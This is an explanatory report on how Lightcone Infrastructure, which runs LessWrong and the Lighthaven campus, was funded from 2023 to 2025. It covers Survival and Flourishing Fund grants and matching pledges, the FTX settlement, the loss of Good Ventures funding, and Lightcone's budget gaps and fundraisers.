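# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants and donation matching for Lightcone Infrastructure, 2023–2025

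## Lightcone, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the loss of other large funders

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence, the more technical AI Alignment Forum, and Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and research programmes. Oliver Habryka leads it, with a core team of seven. Lightcone used to rely mostly on grants from a few large philanthropic funders, but from 2022 onward it lost most of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was the one large funder that remained. SFF collects and evaluates grant applications, chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and founding engineer of Skype.

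LessWrong needs donors because it earns almost nothing. In his November 2024 appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that activity on the site had grown four- or fivefold since 2017. The site gets around 20 million page views a year, but he estimated that advertising at Google's usual rates would bring in only about $40,000 a year, while the site costs more than $1 million. Lighthaven earns money from organisations that rent it for events, but Lightcone bought the hotel property for $16.5 million, spent roughly $6 million renovating it, and pays about $1 million a year in interest on the loan.

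The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund", organises applications and evaluations, and donors then decide where their money goes. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. A separate organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), manages the software and operations.

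Lightcone also helped build the tools that SFF uses to make grants. Lightcone Commons, a grant platform that Lightcone now runs for other philanthropists, grew out of that work. According to the platform's website, more than $100 million in grants has been distributed with the shared tools. Lightcone has therefore both supplied tools for SFF's process and applied for grants through it, which matters when weighing Habryka's praise of the method.

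### How an SFF round works

Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's current rules, an organisation's application also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick payment made before the main evaluation. Only applicants who receive one are guaranteed consideration in the round itself. In the 2024 round, every applicant with a Speculation Grant also qualified for evaluation.

SFF then recruits evaluators, called recommenders. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports twelve for that year, six in a Main Track and three each in a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. Six agreed to be named, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. Few people know this field, and Alexander, for instance, had given Lightcone $100,000 the year before. SFF's recusal rules keep recommenders from judging applicants with whom they have a conflict of interest.

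Each recommender draws up a marginal utility function for each application, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do once the organisation already has a given amount. A recommender might think that a group's first $200,000 is very valuable because it keeps two researchers employed, that the next $200,000 is worth half as much, and that anything beyond that is worth very little. Software can use a recommender's curves to work out how they would spend a budget of any size, by always sending the next dollar where it would do the most good. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves during the round.

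Tallinn, as the funder, also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender allocate the next dollar. SFF calls the method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because participants can try out many ways of delegating the money before any is distributed. In 2024 the software also included an artificial thirteenth recommender, an equal-weighted average of the twelve real ones.

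An applicant's recommended total is the sum of the amounts from these sources, so recommenders don't have to agree. For the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the Freedom Track recommended $352,000, the Main Track $71,000, the Fairness Track nothing and the artificial average $82,000, for a total of $505,000. A few enthusiasts with money to allocate can get an applicant funded even if the others would give it nothing. But if Lightcone's likely enthusiasts have to recuse themselves, recommenders who are indifferent to it will not replace the money those enthusiasts would have allocated.

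Tallinn could make final adjustments to the amounts, and SFF warned that some grants might not happen if they proved difficult or slow to complete. A published recommendation is therefore good evidence of a grant, but not proof that it was paid.

SFF expected the 2024 round to distribute $19.86 million, above its advance estimate of $5 million to $15 million. Recommendations made up $19.01 million of this, of which $3.99 million had already gone out as Speculation Grants. The other $0.85 million came from cases where an organisation's Speculation Grant was larger than its eventual recommendation and it kept the larger sum.

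The last step is payment to a receiving charity. An established nonprofit receives the money itself. A project without charitable status needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes in and administers the money on its behalf. Lightcone does this for several projects, which makes SFF's tables easy to misread. In the 2025 round, Lightcone is listed as the receiving charity in four rows besides its own: AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures, and the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. These grants total $1,197,000, and none of that was general support for LessWrong or Lighthaven.

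Some recommendations also include a matching pledge, marked ‡ by SFF, which the funder pays only in proportion to what other donors give, up to a ceiling. For example, if the pledge is $100,000 at a one-to-one rate and other donors give $60,000, the funder pays $60,000 and keeps the rest. At a lower rate, other donors may have to give several times the pledge before the organisation receives all of it. The sum of the unconditional and matched parts of a recommendation is therefore the most the organisation could receive. In 2025 the entire recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk, was a matching pledge of up to $1,607,000. The 2024 amounts included no matching pledges.

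### FTX and the contraction of 2023

SFF, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund provided most of Lightcone's income in the years before the contraction. The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ended when the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

FTX's collapse harmed Lightcone beyond the loss of future grants. According to Habryka, FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven, but its people encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and he planned the campus on the assumption that philanthropy would cover a yearly shortfall. FTX was gone before the campus could cover its costs. The FTX estate then sued to recover past grants, and Lightcone eventually settled with help from Tallinn and SFC.

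Habryka describes 2023 as the year in which Lightcone went from spending $8 million a year to spending $3 million. That fall of more than 60% probably overstates the hardship. His post puts Lightcone's average spending from 2020 to early 2023 at around $2.3 million a year, excluding Lighthaven's construction, so some of the $8 million must have been for building work, which would have ended anyway.

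Individual donors kept Lightcone running that year. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, co-founder of Ripple and Stellar, each gave $1 million. Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000, which brings the gifts Habryka lists by name to $2.15 million. He also thanks many others for substantial amounts. The two largest gifts together equal two thirds of a year's spending at the reduced level. Lightcone was able to raise large sums outside the institutions when it was in trouble, but it could not count on doing so every year, since neither of the two largest donors had committed to repeat the gift.

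### Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy

The loss of Open Philanthropy's funding was different because the money still existed. Open Philanthropy researches and recommends grants, and most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 to mark its move toward serving many donors, Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre for the study of philanthropy. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy reported that about 15% of funds came from donors other than Good Ventures. A grantee that Good Ventures would not fund therefore had little chance of getting money through Open Philanthropy, even if the staff thought highly of it.

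On 14 June 2024, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, shared a statement on the Effective Altruism Forum in which Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking (Berger (2024), *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*). The foundation said that working across so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to and had time for. It added that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work, and that Good Ventures, not the staff of Open Philanthropy, had made it.

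The statement does not mention Lightcone or the rationality community, the loose movement around LessWrong. A later forum post, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, pointed out that neither organisation had published a list of what it was dropping. The connection between the June announcement and Lightcone therefore rests on accounts from people who were close to the decision, and they stress different things.

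Habryka attributes the exclusion, which he has also called a "blacklist", to concerns about reputation. He says that Open Philanthropy avoids recommending anything that might do unacceptable damage to Moskovitz's reputation, and that it can no longer use Good Ventures' money for a project that does almost any "rationality community building", even if that is a small part of the work and the grant is justified on other grounds. He concedes that the exact boundaries seemed confusing and were still being settled, but he thought they clearly excluded Lightcone. He also maintains that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still considered LessWrong well worth funding.

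Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, says only that Good Ventures left the area before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew Lightcone's support. This is consistent with Habryka's view that the staff had not turned against Lightcone, but it undercuts the impression a reader might get from his post that a renewal was on its way until Good Ventures blocked it. Nobody knows what Open Philanthropy would have decided, or how much it would have given.

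Moskovitz's own remarks at the time fall somewhere between the foundation's statement and Habryka's explanation. He said that every cause took some of his energy, that he found it harder to give that energy where he lacked conviction, and that the burdens he had in mind were not only financial. Harm to reputation could well be one of those burdens, and "limited attention" may be partly a polite way of saying "not convinced". Still, Habryka is inferring the motives of people who had just deprived him of a major source of income, so his account is good evidence that Lightcone was excluded but weaker evidence of why.

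The Good Ventures announcement also can't have caused Lightcone's contraction, because the contraction took place in 2023 and the announcement came in mid-2024. Habryka has said elsewhere that Open Philanthropy told him in about spring 2023 that it would fund only LessWrong at Lightcone. If so, Open Philanthropy's staff first declined to fund the rest of Lightcone's work, and about a year later Good Ventures ruled out funding LessWrong as well. That first decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that the staff would have kept funding all of Lightcone if left to themselves.

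In late 2024 Habryka estimated that Lightcone had lost two thirds of its funders since 2022, and that the FTX settlement would absorb half of what the remaining third gave. He called this arithmetic extremely rough. It counts the three big funders as if they had been the same size, so it is a better guide to how few were left than to how much income Lightcone lost. Lightcone never applied to two other plausible sources, the Long Term Future Fund, which makes grants in the same field, and its sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure. Habryka had a conflict of interest because he had spent 10% to 20% of his time over five years as a manager of the Long Term Future Fund.

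The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for its 2026 round names Moskovitz as a second funder beside Tallinn. The entry for Lightcone reads $178,000 plus a matching pledge of $493,000, "and $3,011,000". The amounts appear to follow the order of the names, which would make the last figure Moskovitz's. It is a recommendation in his name rather than Good Ventures', so it doesn't settle whether the foundation has changed its policy toward Open Philanthropy's recommendations. It does count against reading the exclusion as a permanent judgment on Lightcone. But it came too late to help with the 2024 and 2025 budgets, which Lightcone had to plan as though none of that money would return.

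## How large the budget gap was, and what the fundraisers raised

Lightcone's budget gap is its yearly spending minus its earnings, nearly all of which are rent from events at Lighthaven. Donations and grants have to cover this gap, which was about $3 million for 2025. Habryka expects it to be about $2 million in an ordinary year, and most of the difference comes from one late interest payment.

### The $3 million target for 2025

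When Habryka published *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* in November 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank. He asked for $3 million to cover the next twelve months, or $250,000 a month, so that money would have lasted less than a month without new gifts.

The target was higher than usual because two interest payments on the Lighthaven loan were due in 2025. Lightcone had negotiated a delay of the $1 million payment for 2024 from early November to March 2025, and the payment for 2025 was still due that November.

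In a footnote to Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 appeal, Habryka wrote that this payment moved from 2023 to 2024, but in the main text he called it the 2024 payment, made in 2025. The footnote is probably a mistake, since the main text matches what he wrote during the delay. Either way, the payment was $1 million and was part of the budget that donors were asked to fill for 2025.

The $3 million was also net of Lighthaven's expected income. Habryka expected Lighthaven to cost $1.6 million to run in 2025, plus $1 million for that year's interest, and to earn $2.6 million, so it would break even. That left the deferred $1 million and about $2 million for LessWrong and everything else. Lightcone's total spending would have been closer to $5.6 million, so comparing the $3 million with another charity's full budget understates Lightcone's size.

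Habryka set three milestones of $1 million each:

- The first million would get Lightcone past the March interest payment and keep it going until May.
- The second would last until November, when the next interest payment was due.
- The third would cover that payment and the rest of 2025.

The fundraiser raised roughly $2 million, which on this schedule would keep everything running for most of the year and then leave Lightcone with a $1 million bill it couldn't pay.

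### Lighthaven's forecasts and results

The Lighthaven forecast was the most likely to be wrong, because Lighthaven was the only part of the budget with both large income and large costs. Habryka has published enough figures to compare two years of forecasts with the actual results. In this table, the running costs for 2025 are the reported total of $3.6 million minus the $1 million of interest.

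| Lighthaven, $ millions | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest for the year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

To his credit, Habryka underestimated revenue in both years, but in 2025 he underestimated costs by even more. He had expected running costs to stay flat while revenue grew by more than 40%, because he thought the campus had many inefficiencies to remove and some of the 2024 costs were one-offs. Instead, running costs rose by $1 million. Some of the increase probably came from hosting more events, and he has described part of the spending as investment in the venue. Still, his next cost forecast deserves more scepticism than his next revenue forecast.

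The $400,000 shortfall could turn out to be smaller or larger. About $300,000 of the costs was property tax, and Lightcone has applied for an exemption that would refund what it paid while the application was pending. Habryka says these applications take two to three years. If this one succeeds, Lighthaven will have come close to breaking even in 2025. But later in the same appeal, he gives the year's event revenue as about $3.1 million, which would make the shortfall $500,000.

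Lightcone's budget gap for 2025 was $3.1 million. Lighthaven needed $0.4 million beyond its revenue, LessWrong and the other projects needed about $1.7 million, and the deferred interest added $1 million.

Habryka notes that this almost exactly matched his projection. That was partly because two errors cancelled out. Lighthaven cost donors $0.4 million more than he expected, and the other projects cost them about $0.3 million less.

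One donor in 2024 gave $500 and said he would have given more if he hadn't thought that most of it would go to Lighthaven rather than the website. Habryka replied that the opposite was true, and that, apart from the deferred interest, Lighthaven would end the year within about $100,000 of breaking even. Lighthaven's shortfall and the deferred interest together took $1.4 million, or about 45% of what donors and grantmakers provided, which was slightly less than the donor had assumed. The share should be far lower in a year with only one interest payment.

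### How Lightcone covered the shortfall

The fundraiser closed in January 2025 with just over $2.1 million. About 600 people gave, and Habryka put the average gift at around $3,000, though a few large gifts raise that average. The first of these was $150,000 from a donor known as Drethelin, and Lightcone named part of the gardens after the donor.

Lightcone was still about $900,000 short of its target. Habryka's backup plan was to borrow against a neighbouring building that Lightcone owned outright and valued at about $1 million. Banks were reluctant to lend to a nonprofit with an unusual structure and offered poor rates.

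Lightcone didn't need the loan in the end. SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund provided money in mid-2025, and Habryka credits these grants with making the deferred interest payment possible. Since the payment was due in March, either it was delayed again or Lightcone made it with money that the grants later replaced. The gap is the same size either way, but the timing suggests that Lightcone had very little money to spare that spring.

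The 2025 budget balanced partly because of a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, where Lightcone had never applied before the 2024 appeal. Habryka doubts Lightcone will get another, because the fund's leadership is changing and he expects the new leaders to worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

Habryka said in 2024 that the "Raised" figure on LessWrong's front page would include donations from any source, so the fundraiser's total does not show how much individual supporters gave. Adding institutional grants to the published total may therefore count some money twice.

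### What Lightcone could have cut

Lightcone was asking for $3 million and had $200,000 in the bank. Habryka said in 2024 that it could cut its spending by at most about 20%, even if it dismissed all its specialised software engineers and a third of its core staff. If he meant 20% of the $3 million, that would save $600,000.

His main reason was that $2 million of the $3 million would go on loan interest, and missing those payments would leave Lightcone close to bankruptcy. He expected rent to cover one of the two payments, so only the other counted toward the budget gap, but Lightcone had to make both. He also argued that dismissals would destroy a team culture he had spent years building, and said he would rather move people to other projects. This second argument does less to show what was possible, because it is about what would be wise.

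The most direct challenge came from the commenter CowardlyPersonUsingPseudonym. The budget put the cost of six core staff at $1.4 million, or about $230,000 each, which the commenter thought reasonable for a healthy organisation but not for one fighting to survive. The commenter suggested halving the salaries, considering whether fewer people could do the work, and charging Lighthaven's regular clients nearly as much as they would be willing to pay.

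Habryka replied that Lightcone had already cut pay. Salaries had averaged half their normal level for the previous six to eight months, and he had given up his own entirely. He had also donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023. He added that the $230,000 included office space, food, insurance and payroll taxes, and that salaries themselves were about 20% lower.

He did not think the cut could last. Lightcone's policy was to pay about 70% of what a person could earn in industry, so half pay meant roughly a third of industry pay. He expected to lose staff at that pay, and said he would encourage some of them to leave for better-paid work.

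The 2025 budget seems to have assumed a return to normal pay. If so, the commenter was in effect proposing another year at half pay. That would have saved around $560,000, less than a fifth of the gap, at some risk of losing a team of six or seven people on whom everything depended.

In 2024 Lightcone asked many venue clients for the most they would pay for an event, estimated its own extra cost, and charged the midpoint of the two. For example, if an organiser would pay up to $100,000 and the event cost Lightcone an extra $50,000, the price was $75,000. On average, organisers valued their events at about twice Lightcone's cost, as in this example, so charging the most they would pay would have raised prices by a third. On the $2.6 million that Habryka forecast for 2025, the increase would have been almost $900,000.

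This is an upper limit, because it assumes that Lightcone priced every event this way and that no client would have declined or understated what the venue was worth to them. Habryka conceded that the midpoint rule had been generous, and said that Lightcone had already moved to more ordinary negotiation. He wasn't sure this brought in more money, because people have strong feelings about fairness and resist giving up most of the benefit. But he planned to raise prices, since demand for dates exceeded supply and Lightcone could now afford to turn clients down. Revenue later beat the forecast by $600,000, perhaps partly because of higher prices.

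The commenter was satisfied, thanked the team for its sacrifices and said they would probably donate.

In the discussion of Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 appeal, one reader argued that a website of LessWrong's size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of $1.4 million a year. That figure was the minimum for the whole organisation, not the cost of the site. A year earlier, Habryka had put the site's costs at about $120,000 for servers and about $800,000 for the labour of roughly four people. Someone could therefore keep the pages online for around a tenth of $1.4 million, but without moderation or development.

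Habryka thinks that LessWrong would die slowly, within three or four years, if development slowed a lot. He bases this on the site's first version, which had moderators, working servers and bug fixes but little new development, and whose users left surprisingly quickly. This precedent involves the same site and much the same community, but it is only one case, and the old site may have declined for other reasons too. If he is right, Lightcone could cut deeply for a year without visible damage, which is perhaps why donors and staff see the question so differently.

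### The December 2025 fundraiser

A year later Lightcone again had less than a month's money in the bank. There was no deferred interest this time, so the gap for 2026 was simply the 2025 figure without that payment, or about $2 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal gave three levels:

- At $1.4 million, Lightcone would survive, but with major cuts and a loan against the neighbouring building. Habryka expected the loan to cost about $70,000 a year in interest and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income.
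- At $2 million, it would continue as before, with at least one additional major project and one or two new hires.
- At $3 million, the amount it was seeking, it would also have a reserve and money for more ambitious work.

Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down if it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more. He would start selling Lighthaven and find somewhere for LessWrong's content, but he didn't want to run the site on a much smaller budget in the long run.

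Lightcone's threat to close is more credible than its earlier milestones were. It missed its previous target by about $900,000 and carried on with all its main projects, but that time it had the unused loan to fall back on. The $1.4 million figure is already based on taking out that loan. The $2 million level is less firm, because it includes some growth as well as existing work.

The 2026 forecast also depended on replacing Lighthaven's largest known client. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, brought in about $1.2 million in 2025, more than a third of the venue's revenue, and was moving its summer programme to its own space. Habryka still expected revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026. He argued that MATS paid less per day than almost any other client, which is consistent with the revenue figures. MATS brought in about $240,000 a month during the five months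 it occupied the campus, while other clients brought in an average of about $285,000 a month over the rest of the year.

That difference is not large, though, and Lightcone had to find many smaller bookings to fill a long empty stretch in the calendar. If it had replaced only half of the MATS income, the year's budget gap would have grown by about $600,000. Habryka told one commenter that in many weeks of 2026 he would value a $100,000 booking as highly as a $70,000 donation, because the campus would otherwise be empty.

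Individual donors also changed how much they gave. One person who had given $100,000 the year before decided to give nothing, partly because of doubts about Lightcone's newer projects. A couple gave $100,000, about twice their previous gift, mainly because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies. These donors together gave about $50,000 less than the year before, and the size of the budget gap had little to do with either decision.

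Giving continued well after the first weeks. According to *my 2025 donations so far*, by a donor who gave Lightcone $100,000, SFF would keep matching donations until the end of March 2026. In June 2026, Lightcone's every.org donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million.

The platform's total is probably an undercount, because Lightcone also accepts money elsewhere, and Habryka invited people with large cryptocurrency gifts to contact him directly to avoid the platform's 1% fee. The total is $57,155 above the level at which he expected to shut down and about $543,000 below the $2 million needed to continue as before. Lightcone very likely raised enough to survive, but whether it reached $2 million depends on how much it received outside the platform.

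## How much Survival and Flourishing Fund money reached Lightcone, and what the match added

From 2023 to 2025, SFF recommended $5,237,500 in grants to Lightcone, plus a matching pledge of up to $650,000. Lightcone had much less than that for its operations, because about $1.7 million seems to have gone straight to the FTX estate, and Tallinn now withholds half of what SFF recommends until he has recovered most of the $1.7 million.

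These are all the recommendations to Lightcone for those years in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own list:

| Round | Plain grant | Matching pledge | Receiving charity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first half | $1,733,000 | none | Center for Applied Rationality | General support |
| 2023, second half | $410,000 | none | Center for Applied Rationality | General support |
| Initiative Committee 2024 | $1,720,000 | none | Center for Applied Rationality | General support |
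| Initiative Committee 2024 | $200,000 | none | Center for Applied Rationality | Chip prototypes |
| 2024 | $513,500 | none | Lightcone | General support |
| 2025 | $661,000 | up to $650,000 | Lightcone | General support |
| **Total** | **$5,237,500** | **up to $650,000** | | |

The two Initiative Committee grants were made outside the S-Process. The smaller one paid for prototypes of "flexHEGs", a proposed way of building controls into computer chips, so it did not fund LessWrong or Lighthaven.

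The larger grant was probably for the FTX settlement, although SFF labels it general support. The amount is almost exactly right, and Lightcone's shortage of money in late 2024 is hard to explain if it had received $1.72 million in unrestricted funding that year. However, Habryka says that SFC also contributed to the settlement, while SFF's list names only Tallinn as the source.

Excluding those two grants, SFF recommended $3,317,500 of ordinary support over the three years, almost two thirds of it in 2023. The later rounds were much smaller, and Lightcone received only part of them in cash.

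### Ways to get the total wrong

The correct total for SFF's funding of Lightcone in 2023–2025 is $5,887,500. Searching SFF's list for grants paid to "Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc." gives $3,191,500, counting the matching pledge. That search leaves out some money that belongs in the total and includes some that doesn't.

Searching SFF's grants for Lightcone misses $4,063,000 that SFF sent it through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that used to be Lightcone's umbrella organisation. The missing money includes everything from 2023. Searching for CFAR would also return SFF grants for unrelated projects, such as $20,000 for the organisers of a research summit.

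The same search also includes $1,367,000 for projects that Lightcone only fiscally sponsors. That total consists of the $1,197,000 from the 2025 round, including $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, and $170,000 for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative in 2024. Fiscal sponsors usually charge 6% to 12%, but Habryka says Lightcone mostly charges nothing, so almost none of this money goes toward its own budget.

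A third possible mistake is to add together the two amounts listed for Lightcone in the 2024 round. In its announcement of the results, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Lightcone's recommendation as "$513,500 ($420,000)". The amount in brackets appears to be Lightcone's Speculation Grant, which counts toward the $513,500. The sum, $933,500, would overstate the recommendation by more than 80%.

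It is safest to go by the name of the organisation that SFF meant to support and ignore the receiving charity.

### The FTX settlement and the withheld half

Lightcone paid the FTX estate $1.7 million, which Habryka describes as around half of what Lightcone had received from the FTX Future Fund. He puts the legal fees at another 15%. These figures imply that the original grants were roughly $3.4 million and the legal fees about $500,000.

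Habryka describes the $1.7 million from Tallinn and SFC as a virtual "advance" on future donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of each later recommendation until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million. If SFF recommends $100,000, for example, Lightcone receives $50,000 and the other $50,000 counts toward the $1.29 million. Tallinn would therefore recover that amount only after SFF had recommended another $2.58 million.

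Tallinn is asking for about $410,000 less than he and SFC put in. In a footnote to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka attributes this to complications in the settlement negotiations and to Tallinn's view of what was fair.

The terms are milder than Habryka's word for the withheld money, "garnished", suggests. Lightcone pays no interest and has no deadline. As he describes it, the money comes only out of future recommendations, so if SFF stopped recommending grants to Lightcone, Tallinn would not get the rest back. The drawback for Lightcone is that it has less cash in the years when it is trying to replace its other funders.

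Half of the $661,000 plain grant for 2025 is $330,500. How much Lightcone received from the $513,500 grant for 2024 is harder to work out, because the $420,000 Speculation Grant was already more than half of it. Either Tallinn left that payment out of the arrangement, or Lightcone received more than its half and he has to make up the difference later. Lightcone probably received at least $420,000 from that round.

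If half of each grant counts in full, which is the most generous assumption, Tallinn had recovered $587,250 by the end of 2025, leaving $702,750. The two plain grants averaged about $587,000 a year. At that rate, with half still counting and no matching money, recovering the whole $1.29 million would take more than four years.

Habryka expects it to go faster. He wrote in Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 appeal that if the fundraiser met its target in full, Lightcone would be "very close" to receiving all of its SFF recommendations again. The published amounts don't quite support this. A full match would add $325,000 to the recovered total, leaving $377,750 to recover, which would take another $755,500 of recommendations. He may be counting donations that SFF doesn't list, or he may mean that one more good round would nearly complete the recovery. The second reading is plausible,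 since half of Tallinn's 2026 recommendation, including its matching pledge, would be $335,500.

### How recusals lower the awards

Habryka estimates that about half of SFF's recommenders have had to recuse themselves from judging Lightcone. He says SFF is strict about conflicts of interest, and that Lightcone's staff are friends with many of the people SFF tends to recruit.

Suppose twelve recommenders have equal budgets, and each would give Lightcone $50,000 if they had no conflict of interest. If six have conflicts and must step aside, those six spend their whole budgets on other applicants, and Lightcone gets $300,000. Twelve recommenders without conflicts would have given it $600,000. Habryka makes this comparison, which is fair in that it doesn't count the votes of Lightcone's friends. But it assumes that SFF could find twelve well-informed people with no ties to Lightcone, which may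 not be possible in such a small field. The loss could also be less than half if the remaining recommenders notice that Lightcone is short of money and give it more.

The 2024 results suggest that one recusal can greatly change how much Lightcone receives. The Main Track recommended $439,000 for Lightcone, the Freedom Track $28,000, the Fairness Track nothing, and the artificial average of all recommenders $47,000. One of the three Freedom Track recommenders was Zvi Mowshowitz, who has called Lightcone his "clear number one" among charities. He is also on CFAR's board and describes himself as conflicted. SFF's announcement doesn't list recusals, but he was probably recused, given how little his track recommended for Lightcone. The Freedom Track recommended $3.29 million in total, so an equal share for each recommender would have been about $1.1 million.

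Recusals don't explain everything, though. After that round, SFF simulated what its recommenders would have done with another $5 million or $10 million. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists the results, and Lightcone is not among them. The list omits increases below both $100,000 and 10% of what the organisation asked for, so Lightcone might have received a little more. Still, the recommenders who weren't recused apparently saw better uses for most of the extra money. Habryka takes SFF's grants as a sign that its process rates Lightcone as highly cost-effective. That may be true of the first $500,000, but the simulation gives little support for it beyond that.

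Tallinn withholds half of what remains after recusals. In the example above, recusals cut $600,000 to $300,000, so Tallinn would pay $150,000 in cash. Lightcone has already benefited from the withheld $150,000, because Tallinn spent it on the settlement. The $300,000 lost to recusals went to other charities.

### The match came in December 2025

The late-2024 appeal almost certainly had no SFF match. Habryka mentioned only employers' matching programmes, such as Google's, which would match an employee's donation up to $10,000. The update that Lightcone Infrastructure added in January 2025, when the fundraiser closed, doesn't mention an SFF match either, and SFF's 2024 recommendation didn't include a matching pledge.

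The SFF match was part of the next appeal, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025), published on 13 December 2025. Habryka wrote that SFF would add 12.5% to donations of up to $2.6 million, for a maximum of $325,000.

Those terms are consistent with the $650,000 in SFF's list. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, and 25% of $2.6 million is $650,000. Tallinn keeps half of what SFF recommends, so the cash match rate is 12.5% and the maximum is $325,000.

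| Other donors give | Pledge released (25%) | Cash to Lightcone (12.5%) | Credit toward the $1.29M |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $250 | $125 | $125 |
| $1,457,155 | $364,000 | $182,000 | $182,000 |
| $2,600,000 | $650,000 | $325,000 | $325,000 |

The last column assumes that Tallinn credits the withheld half of the match as he does the withheld half of a plain grant. Habryka's remark about being "very close" to full payments only makes sense if Tallinn does this.

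The middle row uses the every.org total from June 2026. That total is only a rough guide to what SFF paid, because it omits gifts made elsewhere and may include some that arrived after the match ended. If the figure is about right, donors claimed a little over half of the pledge and left about $286,000 unclaimed.

A donor who gives $1,000 can count on the $125 in cash. The other $125 has no immediate use, but it reduces what Tallinn will withhold later by $125. It will be worth that amount if SFF keeps recommending grants until Tallinn has recovered the $1.29 million, and nothing if SFF stops before then. The match is therefore worth between 12.5% and 25% of a gift, depending on decisions SFF has not yet made.

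Habryka included SFF's matching money in the fundraiser's progress bar, so other donors had to give about $1.78 million for the bar to reach $2 million.

### A smaller match at a higher rate

Over the same winter, SFF also matched donations to AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps people start careers in AI safety research. The match was one to one until 31 March 2026, so a $1,000 gift to the camp brought in another $1,000, eight times the matching cash that the same gift brought to Lightcone.

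But the camp's pledge was also much smaller. SFF's list puts it at $110,000, and only $50,000 was left when the camp made its appeal. Another $50,000 in donations would use up the match. If other donors were going to give that much anyway, an extra gift to the camp would not have increased the total it received from SFF.

This was much less of a worry at Lightcone, where the match applied to the first $2.6 million and the fundraiser doesn't seem to have come close to that. Each gift that arrived in time probably brought in an extra 12.5%. The lower rate gave each donor less leverage but made the promised match more reliable.

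The camp also required donors to email it a receipt for their donation on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, and to agree that SFF could contact them to check that the gift was eligible. Lightcone's appeal mentions no such step. SFF may have checked Lightcone's donations in some other way, but donors who cared about the match had good reason to ask.

### What would have happened to the unclaimed money

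A match adds the most when the funder would not otherwise have given the money to anyone. Lightcone wasn't entitled to the part of the pledge that donors didn't match, but SFF's published description of matching pledges doesn't specify what Tallinn would do with that money.

He probably wouldn't have kept unclaimed match money for long. SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million of his money in the 2025 round alone, so whatever was left could easily have gone into another round. SFF also recommended matches for other organizations. In 2025 it recommended 29 matching pledges worth about $9.4 million, and five of them were larger than Lightcone's.

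SFF's simulations suggest where the money might have gone instead. According to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the next $5 million would have included $780,000 paid to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and $580,000 paid to Manifold for Charity, but nothing for Lightcone. With $15 million, two entries paid through Lightcone would have received $180,000 and $40,000, and at least one of them must be a project that Lightcone only sponsors.

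If Tallinn would have spent unclaimed match money this way, a donor who claims it moves money to Lightcone from other charities that SFF's recommenders liked. If a donor gives $1,000 and thinks a dollar does twice as much good at Lightcone as at those charities, the $125 match in cash would have done half as much good elsewhere, so it adds the equivalent of $62.50 for Lightcone. The match adds nothing for a donor who considers the other charities just as good. It adds the full $125 only if Tallinn would otherwise have left the money unspent or spent it on something the donor considers worthless.

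## How far Lightcone depended on Jaan Tallinn, and whether other donors should fill the gap

Tallinn probably supplied between a tenth and a quarter of Lightcone's donations in 2025. That is a lot for one person, but less than one might expect from its last large funder. Lightcone relied on him more in 2024, when he helped pay for the FTX settlement. Lightcone also depends on whoever lent it the money for Lighthaven, but the available evidence on that lender gives only a company's name.

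### Grants, the settlement and the loan

The yearly grants are the easiest tie to measure. Habryka says donations in 2025 almost exactly matched the $3.1 million budget gap, so that figure can be used as the total. Tallinn's share depends on when his grants arrived and how much he withheld, so the table gives three versions.

| Assumption | Cash from Tallinn in 2025 | Share of $3.1M |
|---|---|---|
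| Half of the 2025 plain grant | $330,500 | 11% |
| The same, plus the $420,000 Speculation Grant from the 2024 round | $750,500 | 24% |
| The 2024 and 2025 plain grants in full | $1,174,500 | 38% |

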